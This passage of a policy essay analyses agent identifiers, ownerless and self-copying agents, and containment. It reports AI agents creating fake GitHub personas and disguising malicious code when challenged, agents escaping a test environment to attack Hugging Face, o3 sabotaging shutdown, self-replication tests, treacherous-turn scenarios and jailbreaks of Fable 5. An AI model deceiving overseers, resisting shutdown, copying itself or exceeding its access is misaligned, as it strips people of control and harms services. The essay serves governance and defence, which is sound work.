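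The incident supports the claim that an agent can acquire new identities without anyone suggesting it. But AISI doesn't report that any of the accounts required proof of legal identity. Opening an account without such proof is far easier than obtaining a credential that an issuer has tied to a verified person, and the test isn't evidence that an agent could obtain one.

### How an identifier can limit a misaligned agent

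Advocates can reply that an identifier can work through the operator and the services the agent uses, without influencing the agent's goals. Chan and colleagues point out more generally that restricting an agent's interactions also restricts the harm it can do. If the water company's control system recognises the agent and lets it change pump speeds but not alarm settings, the agent can't disable the alarms by asking. The protection here comes mostly from the permissions. The control system uses the identifier to determine which permissions apply, and it doesn't need a legal owner's name to do so.

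Identifiers can also connect actions that look harmless separately. Suppose an agent makes two suspicious requests at each of ten services, and each service investigates a visitor after five such requests, so none of them reacts. If the services pool their counts under one identifier, the agent passes the limit at the third service, and all ten can then refuse it without blocking every other agent built on the same model. This works only while the agent keeps using the same identifier.

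The fake identities on GitHub are a good test of this reply. Chan and colleagues list such "Sybil attacks", in which one party poses as many, among the problems that anonymous agents make worse. If every agent account had carried a pseudonym tied to its owner, the maintainer could have seen that the author of the code and its supporters had the same owner, and could have alerted that owner. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on the 28th. AISI stopped everything within about an hour of finding out, so an earlier warning could have been valuable.

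An agent posing as a person won't volunteer the pseudonym, though. GitHub would have had to make its human users prove they were human. Otherwise, the agent could have registered its invented personas as people.

Finally, an operator who expects to be held responsible for an agent has a reason to watch it. The effect depends on how well the operator understands the danger. AISI was easy to identify and exists to study such risks, but it had accepted open internet access when models were weaker and admits it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also had an identifiable operator.

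Chan and colleagues themselves name other tools as the most useful against misuse and misalignment, such as oversight layers, which monitor an agent's actions and let a person or a trusted system reject them, and rollbacks, which undo an action afterwards. Both can help with a malfunctioning agent even if few others adopt them, a considerable advantage over an identifier that other services have to recognise.

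Identifiers limit a misaligned agent to the extent that it needs services that check them. The critics are therefore wrong to infer that identifiers are useless against such an agent, though they are right that traceability doesn't deter it by threatening its operator.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues agree that punishing operators won't be enough, and conclude that the law should also give agents something to lose. The law therefore needs thick identity, which establishes what lasting set of goals produced a harmful act, as well as thin identity, which establishes only which human is responsible for it.

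They compare a system with only thin identity to one that, when a Wal-Mart employee murders someone, could punish Wal-Mart but not the employee. Wal-Mart should be liable if a manager ordered the killing or if the company could easily have prevented it. But usually only the employee knows about the plan, and the employee can prevent the murder by not committing it. An agent's operator is often in Wal-Mart's position, because checking every decision would cost more than the agent is worth.

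To deter, the penalty also has to affect whatever has the goals that led to the misbehavior. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to what Betty did, and the law has to punish them together.

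If a copy of an AI model breaks the law, shutting it down ends its project if it was pursuing only its own user's task, but does little to hinder a goal shared by a thousand copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models treat the survival of their copies as partly their own. But models can be sensitive to wording for many reasons, so the effects of a few changed phrases are weak evidence for this.

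### A corporation run by AI

Arbel and colleagues don't try to discover which AIs share a goal. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which would push AIs to sort themselves into groups. It would work as follows:

1. A person registers the A-corp and discloses that they own it. The A-corp can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key. The law treats anything signed with that key as the A-corp's own act.
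3. The manager can issue narrower permissions to other AIs. One might be able to read network settings, and another to spend up to $100.
4. A public registry lets a bank or supplier check the signature and the permission. The owner's name needn't appear in an ordinary transaction, but investigators can obtain it.

This provides thin identity through the registered owner. Owners would normally risk only what they put into the A-corp, although courts could make them pay more if, for example, they underfunded it or used it to hide fraud.

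Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the need for resources. An AI needs computing power and usually money, whatever its goals, and the A-corp would hold both. If the manager gives full control to an AI with different goals, that AI can spend everything on its own projects or commit an offence for which the A-corp has to pay. The manager has no legal remedy. Managers therefore have a reason to share broad powers only with AIs whose goals match their own, and A-corps that choose badly run out of money and computing power. Over time, each surviving A-corp should behave like one agent with consistent goals, and a court can influence that agent by taking its assets.

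An invented example shows how this could work and where it would fail. Suppose an A-corp with $200,000 could earn $20,000 from an illegal shortcut, with a 25% chance that a court would order it to pay $150,000. The expected penalty is $37,500, so the shortcut isn't worthwhile. An A-corp with only $40,000 can't lose more than that, so its expected penalty is $10,000 and it gains on average by breaking the law. This is the judgment-proof problem again, with an AI in place of the uninsured operator.

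An AI could also do harm without using the key. Arbel and colleagues write that without the certificate, an A-corp has legally done nothing. That rule suits contracts and payments, which are worthless without legal recognition, but an intrusion or a fake account works just as well unsigned. A court would then have to connect the act to the A-corp by ordinary investigation, as it would today.

The proposal would also need to be compulsory, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, and some businesses would prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to present credentials for economically significant acts and require businesses to check them. A business that didn't check could share liability for any harm the agent caused. Arbel and colleagues argue that this would also restrain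 an AI that secretly copied itself elsewhere, because the copy would be "unbanked" and would struggle to buy computing power. The copy could still steal computing power or buy it from somebody who ignored the rule.

### The objections they consider

Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties need only change an AI's behaviour, whether or not it feels anything. They have built an online simulation in which language models adapt to changing legal penalties. But when somebody challenged the malicious code in the AISI incident, the agent responded to the threat of exposure by making its earlier activity look innocent. An agent that responds to incentives may learn to hide its offences rather than stop committing them.

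An AI might also behave well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly, which AI safety researchers call a "treacherous turn". An A-corp could give it that power. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could watch and confiscate the A-corp's resources, that a legal way to get rich would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would defend the order they profit from. They don't claim that this solves the whole problem. They also acknowledge that a human owner could take out all the A-corp's money and close it, which may make the legal route less attractive.

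Their answer is weakest for a catastrophe, because the threat of confiscation restrains only an AI that will need its resources later. It would not deter an AI that could achieve its goal in a single act or was strong enough to ignore the court. The article says it will answer objections about one-off catastrophic harm and about criminals who switch identities, but its section of replies addresses neither.

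They also consider the worry that successful A-corps would gradually take economic control away from humans. They reply that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money. They add that humans would still vote and make the laws. This reply assumes that humans would keep political power after most of the wealth had moved elsewhere, which is what people who raise the objection doubt.

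### Misalignment that no identifier reaches

Several kinds of misalignment would be just as dangerous if every agent had an operator and a perfect identifier. The most ordinary is harm that an agent does within its permissions. Arbel and colleagues mention an experiment in which trading agents, without being asked, developed "pump-and-dump" schemes, which push up a share's price before selling. An exchange could know whose agent placed each order and still miss the scheme. Similarly, an agent that reviews safety software could approve a dangerous flaw. Its signature would be on the approval, but people would find the flaw only if somebody checked the work.

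Identifiers also offer little protection against an agent that stays inside its developer's systems. An agent that helps train the next model could pass on its own unintended goals without contacting an outside service. The developer already knows whose agent it is, and would have to examine what the agent is doing to the new model to catch the problem.

An agent could work through people instead. If it persuades an employee to override a safety system, the employee logs in under their own name, and every identity check correctly identifies them. The log would record a human decision, and investigators would find the agent only if they asked who had been advising the employee.

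Many agents could also cause harm together, even if each is registered and stays within its limits. If 10,000 registered agents react to the same false report by withdrawing their owners' money from one bank, the bank may fail before anyone has looked up the owners. The owners did nothing wrong, and suspending any one agent would make almost no difference.

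## Ownerless agents and detection by a missing owner

An ownerless agent has nobody a victim could contact or sue, and no operator who might be more careful under threat of a penalty. Advocates think identifiers could still help, because an agent without an owner would stand out once nearly all other agents had one.

### Four kinds of ownerless agent

An agent can end up without an owner in several ways:

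- A forgotten agent keeps running after its operator has stopped paying attention to it. The operator still exists and could take charge again if somebody pointed the agent out.
- A lost agent has a creator who can no longer control it or whom nobody can identify, perhaps because a company closed and its records disappeared.
- A deliberately untraceable agent has a creator who cut the connection on purpose, for example to avoid tax or prosecution.
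- A self-copied agent has put copies of itself on machines that neither its developer nor its operator controls.

These kinds can overlap, since somebody could deliberately release an agent that then copies itself.

Forgotten agents are the only kind of ownerless agent that organisations already seem to have in large numbers. Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure* describes a Cloud Security Alliance survey which suggests that 82% of organisations have unknown agents running on their systems, although 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents. Many agents keep their permissions after finishing their work. The survey was commissioned by Token Security, a security vendor. The 82% doesn't show how many organisations have agents with no owner, because an employee may use an agent every day without the IT department knowing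 about it.

Lost agents are still mostly hypothetical. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a hypothetical automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers, takes payments and fulfils its contracts. If the record of its ownership disappeared, the newsletter would keep running. Companies close and people lose passwords often enough that small cases like this have probably happened, but nobody would have had much reason to report them.

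Conway Research offers software for the third kind. Its program, Automaton, is an agent meant to pay for its own servers, improve itself and make copies, with "No human operator required". If it can't pay, it stops. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with the project's founder, says thousands of these agents are already running, but this isn't an independent count. Someone has to download and start the program, so each agent begins with an operator and becomes ownerless only if that person gives up control or hides.

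Probably few such agents can support themselves yet. samiopenlife's *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, a blog post written as an agent's own accounts, reports income of about 2% of running costs. One unverified post is weak evidence, but *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also describes self-funding agents as an emerging prospect that still faces technical barriers.

### Tests of agents that copy themselves

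As far as public evidence shows, by late 2026 AI agents had copied themselves beyond anyone's control only in tests. The tests have advanced quickly. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the separate skills an agent would need to copy itself this way, such as obtaining money and computing power. The models succeeded at many of the tasks but did not pose a credible threat of replication.

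A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told agents to break into a test server and install a working copy of an AI model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Both were copying an open-weight model because they had no access to their own parameters. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre chip, copied itself in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. In one demonstration, it spread to three more machines in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

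These figures measure what the agents can do under easy conditions. Each target had one deliberate weakness and no defences, and the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". GPT-5.4's success rate was 33% when refusals were excluded, but 15% (12 of 82 runs) when they were counted.

Air and colleagues didn't test whether agents would copy themselves without being told to, but they cite earlier work in which more than half of the tested models tried to do so under operational pressure. Some models in that work also tried to copy their parameters elsewhere when told that a new model would replace them.

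Anthropic published a study on 12 October 2026 of models that might spread through household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that an openly available model reached every machine on an eight-machine network in four of five trials, after Anthropic had made the machines trivial to break into. Five trials are too few to give a reliable success rate. Anthropic forecast that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

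### What a missing owner reveals

Investigators normally use an identifier to find the owner of an agent already under suspicion. In detection by absence, the lack of a verified owner is the reason for suspicion. This reason is weak unless nearly all legitimate agents have an owner binding, as the earlier example of a million agents showed.

Suppose that there are 1,000,000 legitimate agents and 10 ownerless ones, and that no ownerless agent has a binding. If 95% of the legitimate agents have one, 50,000 don't. A search for agents without a binding then returns 50,010, of which 1 in 5,001 is ownerless. The table shows how this changes with adoption, and how long it would take to check every result if each check took ten minutes:

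| Legitimate agents with an owner binding | Agents flagged | Share that are ownerless | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50,010 | 1 in 5,001 | 8,335 hours |
| 99% | 10,010 | 1 in 1,001 | 1,668 hours |
| 99.9% | 1,010 | 1 in 101 | 168 hours |
| 99.99% | 110 | 1 in 11 | 18 hours |

At 95% adoption, the search would take four people a full year, while at 99.9% one person could finish it in about a month. Most of the benefit therefore comes from registering the last few per cent of agents, which are likely to belong to hobbyists, people who value their privacy and companies with old software. Current practice is far from either level, since most organisations don't yet treat agents as having identities of their own.

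The number of ownerless agents matters too. If there were 10,000 instead of 10, 1 in 6 flagged agents would be ownerless even at 95% adoption. So the method works worst early on, when there are few ownerless agents and they would be easiest to stop.

### False and stale bindings

Some ownerless agents will have a binding that is false or out of date. An agent might steal an identifier or register under an invented name, as agents did on GitHub in the British government's test. Or its binding may name somebody who no longer controls it. If there are $L$ legitimate agents, a share $a$ of which have a binding, and $U$ ownerless agents, a share $m$ of which have a false or stale one, the proportion of flagged agents that are ownerless is

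$$\frac{U(1-m)}{L(1-a) + U(1-m)}$$

If 4 of the 10 ownerless agents have such a binding, the search flags 1,006 agents at 99.9% adoption, of which 6, or about 1 in 168, are ownerless. It misses the 4 with bindings, and would still miss them if every legitimate agent had a binding.

The kinds of ownerless agent differ in how likely they are to escape a search:

| Kind | What a service would probably see | Would a search for missing owners find it? |
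|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | A valid identifier that names the operator | Not until its credential expires |
| Lost | An identifier that names a closed company, or none | Sometimes |
| Deliberately untraceable | No identifier, or a stolen or purchased one | Only if the creator didn't supply a false one |
| Self-copied | The original agent's identifier if the copy took its credentials, otherwise none | Only if the copy has no working credentials |

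The search would therefore miss most forgotten agents, the only kind of ownerless agent that already seems common. One remedy is to make every binding expire unless the owner renews it, so that a stale binding eventually becomes a missing one. A company that finds a forgotten agent this way can revoke its access.

However, busy owners will also forget to renew the bindings of agents they still use. If 2% of renewals are late at any given time, a search at 99.9% adoption flags about 20,000 more legitimate agents, and only 1 in about 2,100 flagged agents is ownerless. Automatic renewal would avoid these false alarms, but it would also renew the bindings of forgotten agents.

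### The AULA admission rule

*Law at the Speed of AI*, which its authors completed in November 2026, would have services refuse agents that have no owner instead of investigating them. Its proposed system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), includes a registry that links each agent to an identified legal person. A service that adopts the admission rule would deal with a visiting agent as follows:

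1. The agent presents a credential that leads back to an entry in the registry.
2. The service's software follows the chain from the agent, through any agent that created it, to the person or company that answers for it.
3. If the chain is missing or has expired, or if the agent claims more authority than its parent had, the service refuses to deal with it.

Each copy of an agent needs its own registry entry under the agent that made it, so an unregistered copy has no valid credential. An agent whose creator set it up to act on its own behalf can't register, because the registry requires clear ownership. An agent that has lost contact with its owner is refused once its credential expires or it misses a required check-in.

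A company can adopt the rule without waiting for a law or for other companies. Some banks have already begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they can't tell what the customer has authorised.

Refusing unregistered agents saves a service the cost of investigating them but loses it legitimate business. Suppose that all the agents in the earlier example visit one service, which earns $10 from each legitimate agent. At 95% adoption, refusing unregistered agents costs the service $500,000 and keeps out 10 ownerless agents, so it is worthwhile only if those 10 would have caused more than $50,000 of damage each on average. At 99.9% adoption, that threshold falls to $1,000. Few services will want to be the first to refuse unregistered agents, yet owners have little reason to register until many services do. Banks might do so early because a single bad transaction can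 cost them a lot, and a government could require registration in regulated industries.

According to the proposal, its benefit depends on coverage. Harm is expected to fall as more agents register, but the registered share shrinks whenever people deploy unregistered agents. The project team is running simulations to measure the effect and has not yet reported results. The company Nooriam develops the protocols that AULA would use, so the project has a commercial interest behind it.

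AULA's rule, like any rule about refusing access, wouldn't stop a self-copying agent from breaking into a device and using its processor. It could stop the agent from renting a server or selling its work to a business that checks, and the agent would have fewer places to do either as more businesses joined. An operator with the means and motive could still stay outside the system.

There is also no obvious body to run a registry for the whole internet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes open environments in which agents deal with strangers and no central authority governs them. Different registries could apply very different rules. *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (Morrison, 2026), an individual proposal in the IETF's draft series, would let an agent with no human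 or organisation behind it register itself and receive payments when others look up its record. If such registries became common, a service could no longer assume that a registered agent had an owner, and would itself have to check for the owner binding.

### Looking for traces

Investigators can also search for ownerless agents without using identifiers. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations. They identified 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave, and rated how feasible each is to monitor and how valuable it would be. This table gives their ratings for five of the traces, along with ownerless agents that each would probably miss:

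| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Agents it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published conversations in which an AI manipulates or disobeys users | High | High | Those that don't talk to people |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires | High | High | Those that do ordinary paid work |
| Network traffic to companies that host models | Medium | High | Those that run their own model |
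| Unexpected connections, or copies on other machines | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High | Those hidden on private machines |
| Activity at a pace that no person could keep up | Medium | Low | Those that slow down |

Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to model providers the most reliable structural trace. The most capable models need a lot of computing power each time they reason through a problem, and only a few cloud companies supply it, so an agent that uses one of these models has to contact such a company at every step. The traffic also leads to an account that somebody pays for, even if the agent shows no identifier to anyone else.

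This trace would miss an agent that runs its own model. The copies in Air and colleagues' experiment needed no outside service once they were working, and a small model spreading through household devices wouldn't either. For now, such agents would be less capable than the best hosted ones. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see less as agents move from cloud services to private machines, and that cloud companies hold much of the best evidence. When they published in June 2026, they had no confirmed loss-of-control incident to test their methods on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face the next month escaped their test environment, but they were instances of OpenAI's models and OpenAI could stop them.

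A company has a better view of its own computers. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) describe a program they built to look for unapproved agents on Windows machines. They argue that behaviour alone can't identify an agent, because every agent has a possible "behavioural twin", the same program running the same commands but connected to a service that doesn't use AI. Their detector therefore checks which service a program is contacting, and combines this with evidence such as settings files and installed software.

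The detector was tested on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, three AI components that weren't agents and nine harmless workloads, and the test was repeated five times. Two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin, while the detector flagged none and found every agent in most of the runs. But it missed agents that ran only briefly, and a single scan caught an agent with intermittent activity about a third of the time. If scans were independent, six of them would catch such an agent with probability $1 - (2/3)^6 \approx 0.91$. The test is too small to show how well the detector would work across a large company, but it suggests that a search for agents needs some information about identity, even if it identifies the service an agent contacts and not the agent's owner.

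Traces and owner bindings can make up for each other's weaknesses. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual automated purchases of computing resources. Suppose such a monitor flags 9 of the 10 ownerless agents and 1% of the million legitimate ones. By itself, it produces 10,009 alarms, of which about 1 in 1,112 is correct. If investigators look only at the 50,010 agents without a binding at 95% adoption, they get 509 alarms, of which about 1 in 57 is correct. That is a higher share of correct alarms than 99.9% adoption gives without a monitor. The calculation assumes that legitimate agents without a binding don't set off the monitor more often than other legitimate agents, and that no ownerless agent has a false or stale binding.

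### Who should answer for an untraceable agent?

Once someone finds an ownerless agent, the law still has to decide who is responsible for it. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose 2023 column Fagan discusses, suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent created without instructions. He thought leaving such agents' income untaxed would be a bad idea, because people could renounce ownership of an AI and keep using its services tax-free.

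Fagan thinks ordinary property law can assign an owner to an AI agent. If the agent is traceable to a creator, he would apply accession, the rule by which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. He would also apply accession to an untraceable agent on a server that only one person or company uses. If an untraceable agent is on a shared cloud service, he would apply first possession, which gives an unowned thing to whoever first takes control of it. The owner would be the first party to gain decrypted access to the agent and take custody of it.

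His main concern is economic. An ownerless tax-filing service that paid no tax could undercut its competitors, whereas an owner would have to pay the tax and have a reason to improve the service. For agents that do more harm than good, he proposes that governments or charities offer bounties to whoever claims them. If an agent is worth $5,000 to a new owner but would cost $20,000 to secure and insure, nobody will claim it for a bounty of less than $15,000.

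These rules suit a lost newsletter better than a dangerous agent. A new owner can be held responsible for what the agent does next, but making them liable for what it did before would be unfair, and few people would claim an agent on those terms. Its earlier victims would need something like the compensation fund that pays people injured by untraced drivers. Accession, applied literally, could also make someone the owner of an agent that broke into their home server.

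Self-copying is a further problem because taking custody of one copy leaves the others running. If the government pays for each copy, a bounty hunter earns more by letting the agent spread before catching it. A dishonest hunter could also release an agent and then claim the reward. To prevent this, the government would have to find out who released the agent, but it offered the bounty because nobody could trace the agent's creator.

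## Containing a fast-moving incident

An agent can keep doing damage while people look for its owner. Containment means stopping that damage from growing, even if no one yet knows what caused it or who should pay.

### Four delays

The time it takes to contain an incident has four parts. Somebody has to detect the incident, attribute it to a particular agent, account or company, reach a person or system able to act, and revoke the agent's access. Suppose that an agent takes 100 harmful actions a minute, such as trying stolen passwords on customers' accounts, and that each step starts only when the one before it has finished. The table compares slow and fast attribution:

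| Step | Slow attribution | Harmful actions | Fast attribution | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 60 minutes | 6,000 | 60 minutes | 6,000 |
| Attribute | 3 days | 432,000 | 5 minutes | 500 |
| Reach | 60 minutes | 6,000 | 60 minutes | 6,000 |
| Revoke | 5 minutes | 500 | 5 minutes | 500 |
| Total | 74 hours 5 minutes | 444,500 | 2 hours 10 minutes | 13,000 |

Faster attribution prevents 97% of the harmful actions. Once attribution takes five minutes, speeding it up further makes little difference. Reducing it from five minutes to zero would prevent 500 actions, while halving the time to detection would prevent 3,000.

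The example favours identifiers because detection takes only an hour. If detection took 54 days, as it did after an OpenAI agent got into the Australian Medicare portal, the same improvement in attribution would shorten the incident by only about 5%. The example also assumes the harm grows steadily. An agent that needs ten minutes to copy a hospital's patient records will have finished before anyone detects it, so faster attribution couldn't prevent the copying.

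A service that notices the agent can block it without waiting for attribution, as Hugging Face did in July. But if the agent divides its actions equally among ten services and only one blocks it, after 65 minutes, the block prevents about 10% of the harmful actions in the slow case, because the agent carries on at the other nine. A shared identifier would let those nine refuse it sooner.

### Stopping an agent without its operator's name

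An agent that uses a hosted model can't choose its next step without calling the model, so the provider can stop it by refusing calls from the agent's session. If Dana's sub-agent had carried an identifier for its provider and session, the dealer could have sent that identifier to the provider, which could have ended the session without telling him who Dana was. If the identifier had named only the provider, this would have taken longer, because the provider would have had to search its sessions for the one that matched the dealer's log.

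Chan and colleagues suggest that records of past incidents could cover a single instance, every instance with certain instructions, one user or a whole system. Revocation could apply at the same levels. If planted text has hijacked one session, the provider needs to end only that session, but a dangerous flaw in a model may justify suspending access for everyone who uses it.

The operator's identity matters when the provider can't contain the incident alone. A banned operator can return within minutes by opening a new account, unless the provider can recognise the person. If the agent runs an open-weight model on the operator's own machine, there is no provider to contact. Ending the session also doesn't stop programs the agent has already installed or cancel payments it has scheduled. Bengio and colleagues assign the job of reversing such effects to whoever controls the environment the agent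 runs in, which may be the operator.

Sometimes only the operator knows how to stop an agent safely. Cutting off an agent that is halfway through changing the pressure at a water plant could do more damage than letting it finish. In that situation, the phone number of the engineer on duty is more useful than the company's registered name.

### Expiry, revocation lists and status checks

Other services may still accept the agent's credentials after the provider has ended its session. The simplest protection is to make credentials expire quickly. An issuer might give an agent a token that works for an hour and keep replacing it until told to stop. The last token will then have half an hour left on average, so an agent taking 100 actions a minute will take about 3,000 more. With five-minute tokens, the average falls to 250. But 10,000 agents would then need 2,000 renewals a minute instead of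 167, and if the issuer's system failed, they would all lose access within five minutes.

A revocation list lets an issuer cancel a credential before it expires. The issuer publishes a signed list of cancelled serial numbers, and services that download it refuse any credential on it. If the issuer updates the list every hour and a service downloads it every hour, a cancelled credential can keep working for almost two hours. A service that never downloads the list will accept the credential until it expires.

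With a status check, the service checks with the issuer each time an agent presents a credential. Revocation then takes effect almost at once, but each request is slightly slower and the issuer learns which services the agent visits. If the service admits agents when the issuer doesn't respond, an attacker can defeat revocation by overloading the issuer's server, but if it refuses them, the same attack shuts out every legitimate agent. Web browsers have generally taken the first option, loading a website even when they can't check whether its certificate has been revoked.

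### Signals between services

Services can also subscribe to warnings from each other. When one service cancels an agent's session, it sends its subscribers a signed message with the agent's identifier, the type of event and the time. They check the signature and close any session under that identifier. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online logins, has published a standard for such messages called the Shared Signals Framework.

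These messages reach only subscribers, and they don't help a service that uses a different identifier for the agent. A recipient may also be reasonably reluctant to cut off a customer based only on another company's message, since a mistaken message spreads as quickly as a correct one.

None of these methods cancels credentials that the agent obtained elsewhere, such as the working passwords that OpenAI's agents found during the July attack. Bengio and colleagues report that Google Cloud ties each agent's credentials to a trusted environment, so that they don't work on another machine. A company can also keep its passwords in a gateway that adds them to the agent's requests, so that the agent never holds them. Closing the gateway then cuts off the agent's access to every service behind it. Neither measure stops the agent from using someone else's password that it finds.

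The agent must not be able to reach the controls either. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running kill switches on a separate control system that the agent can't tamper with. The July agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems, so a switch on one of those systems might not have worked.

### Emergency contacts

The example allows an hour for reaching someone, which may be optimistic. Chan and colleagues argue for IDs partly because people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. An identifier could include an emergency contact, much as some websites publish a security.txt file with an address for reporting vulnerabilities.

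The contact should reach staff who are on duty at all hours and have the authority to stop a session. If it also accepts reports in a standard format, software can pause the agent before anyone reads them. Anthropic is building something similar for reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a team to monitor the company's main reporting channels around the clock.

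Contacts go out of date, and people stop checking inboxes. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal sat in an inbox for almost 36 hours, long enough for the agent in the example to take about 216,000 actions. Issuers could test contacts with unannounced drills and suspend the identifiers of operators who don't answer. The staff who answer also need a way to verify callers, since someone could disrupt a competitor by falsely reporting its agents as dangerous.

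### Revoking access for sub-agents

With cascading revocation, cancelling an agent's credential also stops its sub-agents, because services check the whole chain of signatures behind each one. The issuer can instead look up all the descendants and cancel their credentials one by one, but it has to cancel the parent's first, or the parent may start replacements.

If each agent starts five others, the first has 30 descendants after two generations and 780 after four. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic's Managed Agents framework limits the depth of delegation and the number of agents that can run at once in a session. These limits keep a manageable number of credentials to cancel.

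A cascade of cancellations fails at any service that checks only the last credential in the chain. It also doesn't reach a sub-agent that has opened its own account, or an ownerless copy that never had a credential. It can also stop too many agents. If planted text has hijacked only one of the 30 descendants, cancelling the first agent's credential stops the other 29 as well.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

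In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off some users of two AI models, and Anthropic cut off every user of both. The case is a hard test of whether better identification would make revocation more precise, although nobody was trying to stop a particular agent.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was limited to a small number of trusted partners doing defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order to suspend access arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and covered every foreign national inside or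 outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

Anthropic confirmed in a later post that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" when the order took effect. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after it imposed them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 earlier, after the government approved their access on 26 June. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at around 100.

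The cut-off itself was fast. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, citing a source familiar with the company. Amazon's cloud service also offered the models, so Anthropic had to ask Amazon to revoke access too. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (IsDown, 2026) reproduces Amazon's notice to customers, with an update stamped 1:26 am on 13 June. If that time is in UTC, the update appeared about four hours after the order, though Amazon may have cut off access sooner.

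An agent identifier wouldn't have allowed a narrower cut-off. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, which criticises the order, points out that users don't state their nationality when they register and can hide their location with a VPN. A verified name doesn't establish nationality either. Anthropic would have needed proof of nationality from each user before the order arrived, perhaps a credential showing only that the holder was a US national.

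Many people also used the models without their own accounts. Companies had built the models into internal tools and agents that foreign employees could use (National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Verifying that an account belonged to an American company would not have shown which employee was behind a request.

Nationality was also a poor way to identify dangerous users. The commerce secretary feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a letter that Reuters saw and Dawn reported on. Such users would be unlikely to register truthfully, and Chinese companies had already used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. A nationality check would have spared American customers the shutdown, but it would have excluded millions of harmless foreigners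 and probably missed many of the people the government was worried about.

Anthropic's eventual remedy was a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests regardless of who sends them. Anthropic says that in over 99% of cases it blocks the technique Amazon reported. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. When a danger comes from one way of using a model, blocking that use can be more precise than deciding which users to allow.

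### Wrongful shutdown

Fast revocation leaves little time to check whether it is justified. Suppose automatic monitoring covers a million agents, 20 of which turn harmful on a given day. It catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others, or about 100. If every flagged agent is shut down, about 85% of the shutdowns are mistakes.

That can still be acceptable if the shutdown is only a short pause. If each of the 18 harmful agents would have done $6,000 of damage before a person could review the case, pausing all 118 agents prevents $108,000 in damage. The policy is worthwhile as long as the 100 wrongful pauses cost less than $1,080 each on average. Interrupting an agent that is comparing air fares costs almost nothing, but interrupting one that controls hospital equipment could cost far more.

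A milder response does less harm when it is a mistake. Bengio and colleagues describe IBM's "containment ladder", which starts by limiting how often an agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down permanently only in critical cases. If a service slowed the agent in the example from 100 actions a minute to 5 as soon as it detected the incident, the agent could take 300 harmful actions instead of 6,000 in the hour spent reaching someone. An agent slowed by mistake would lose time but could finish its work.

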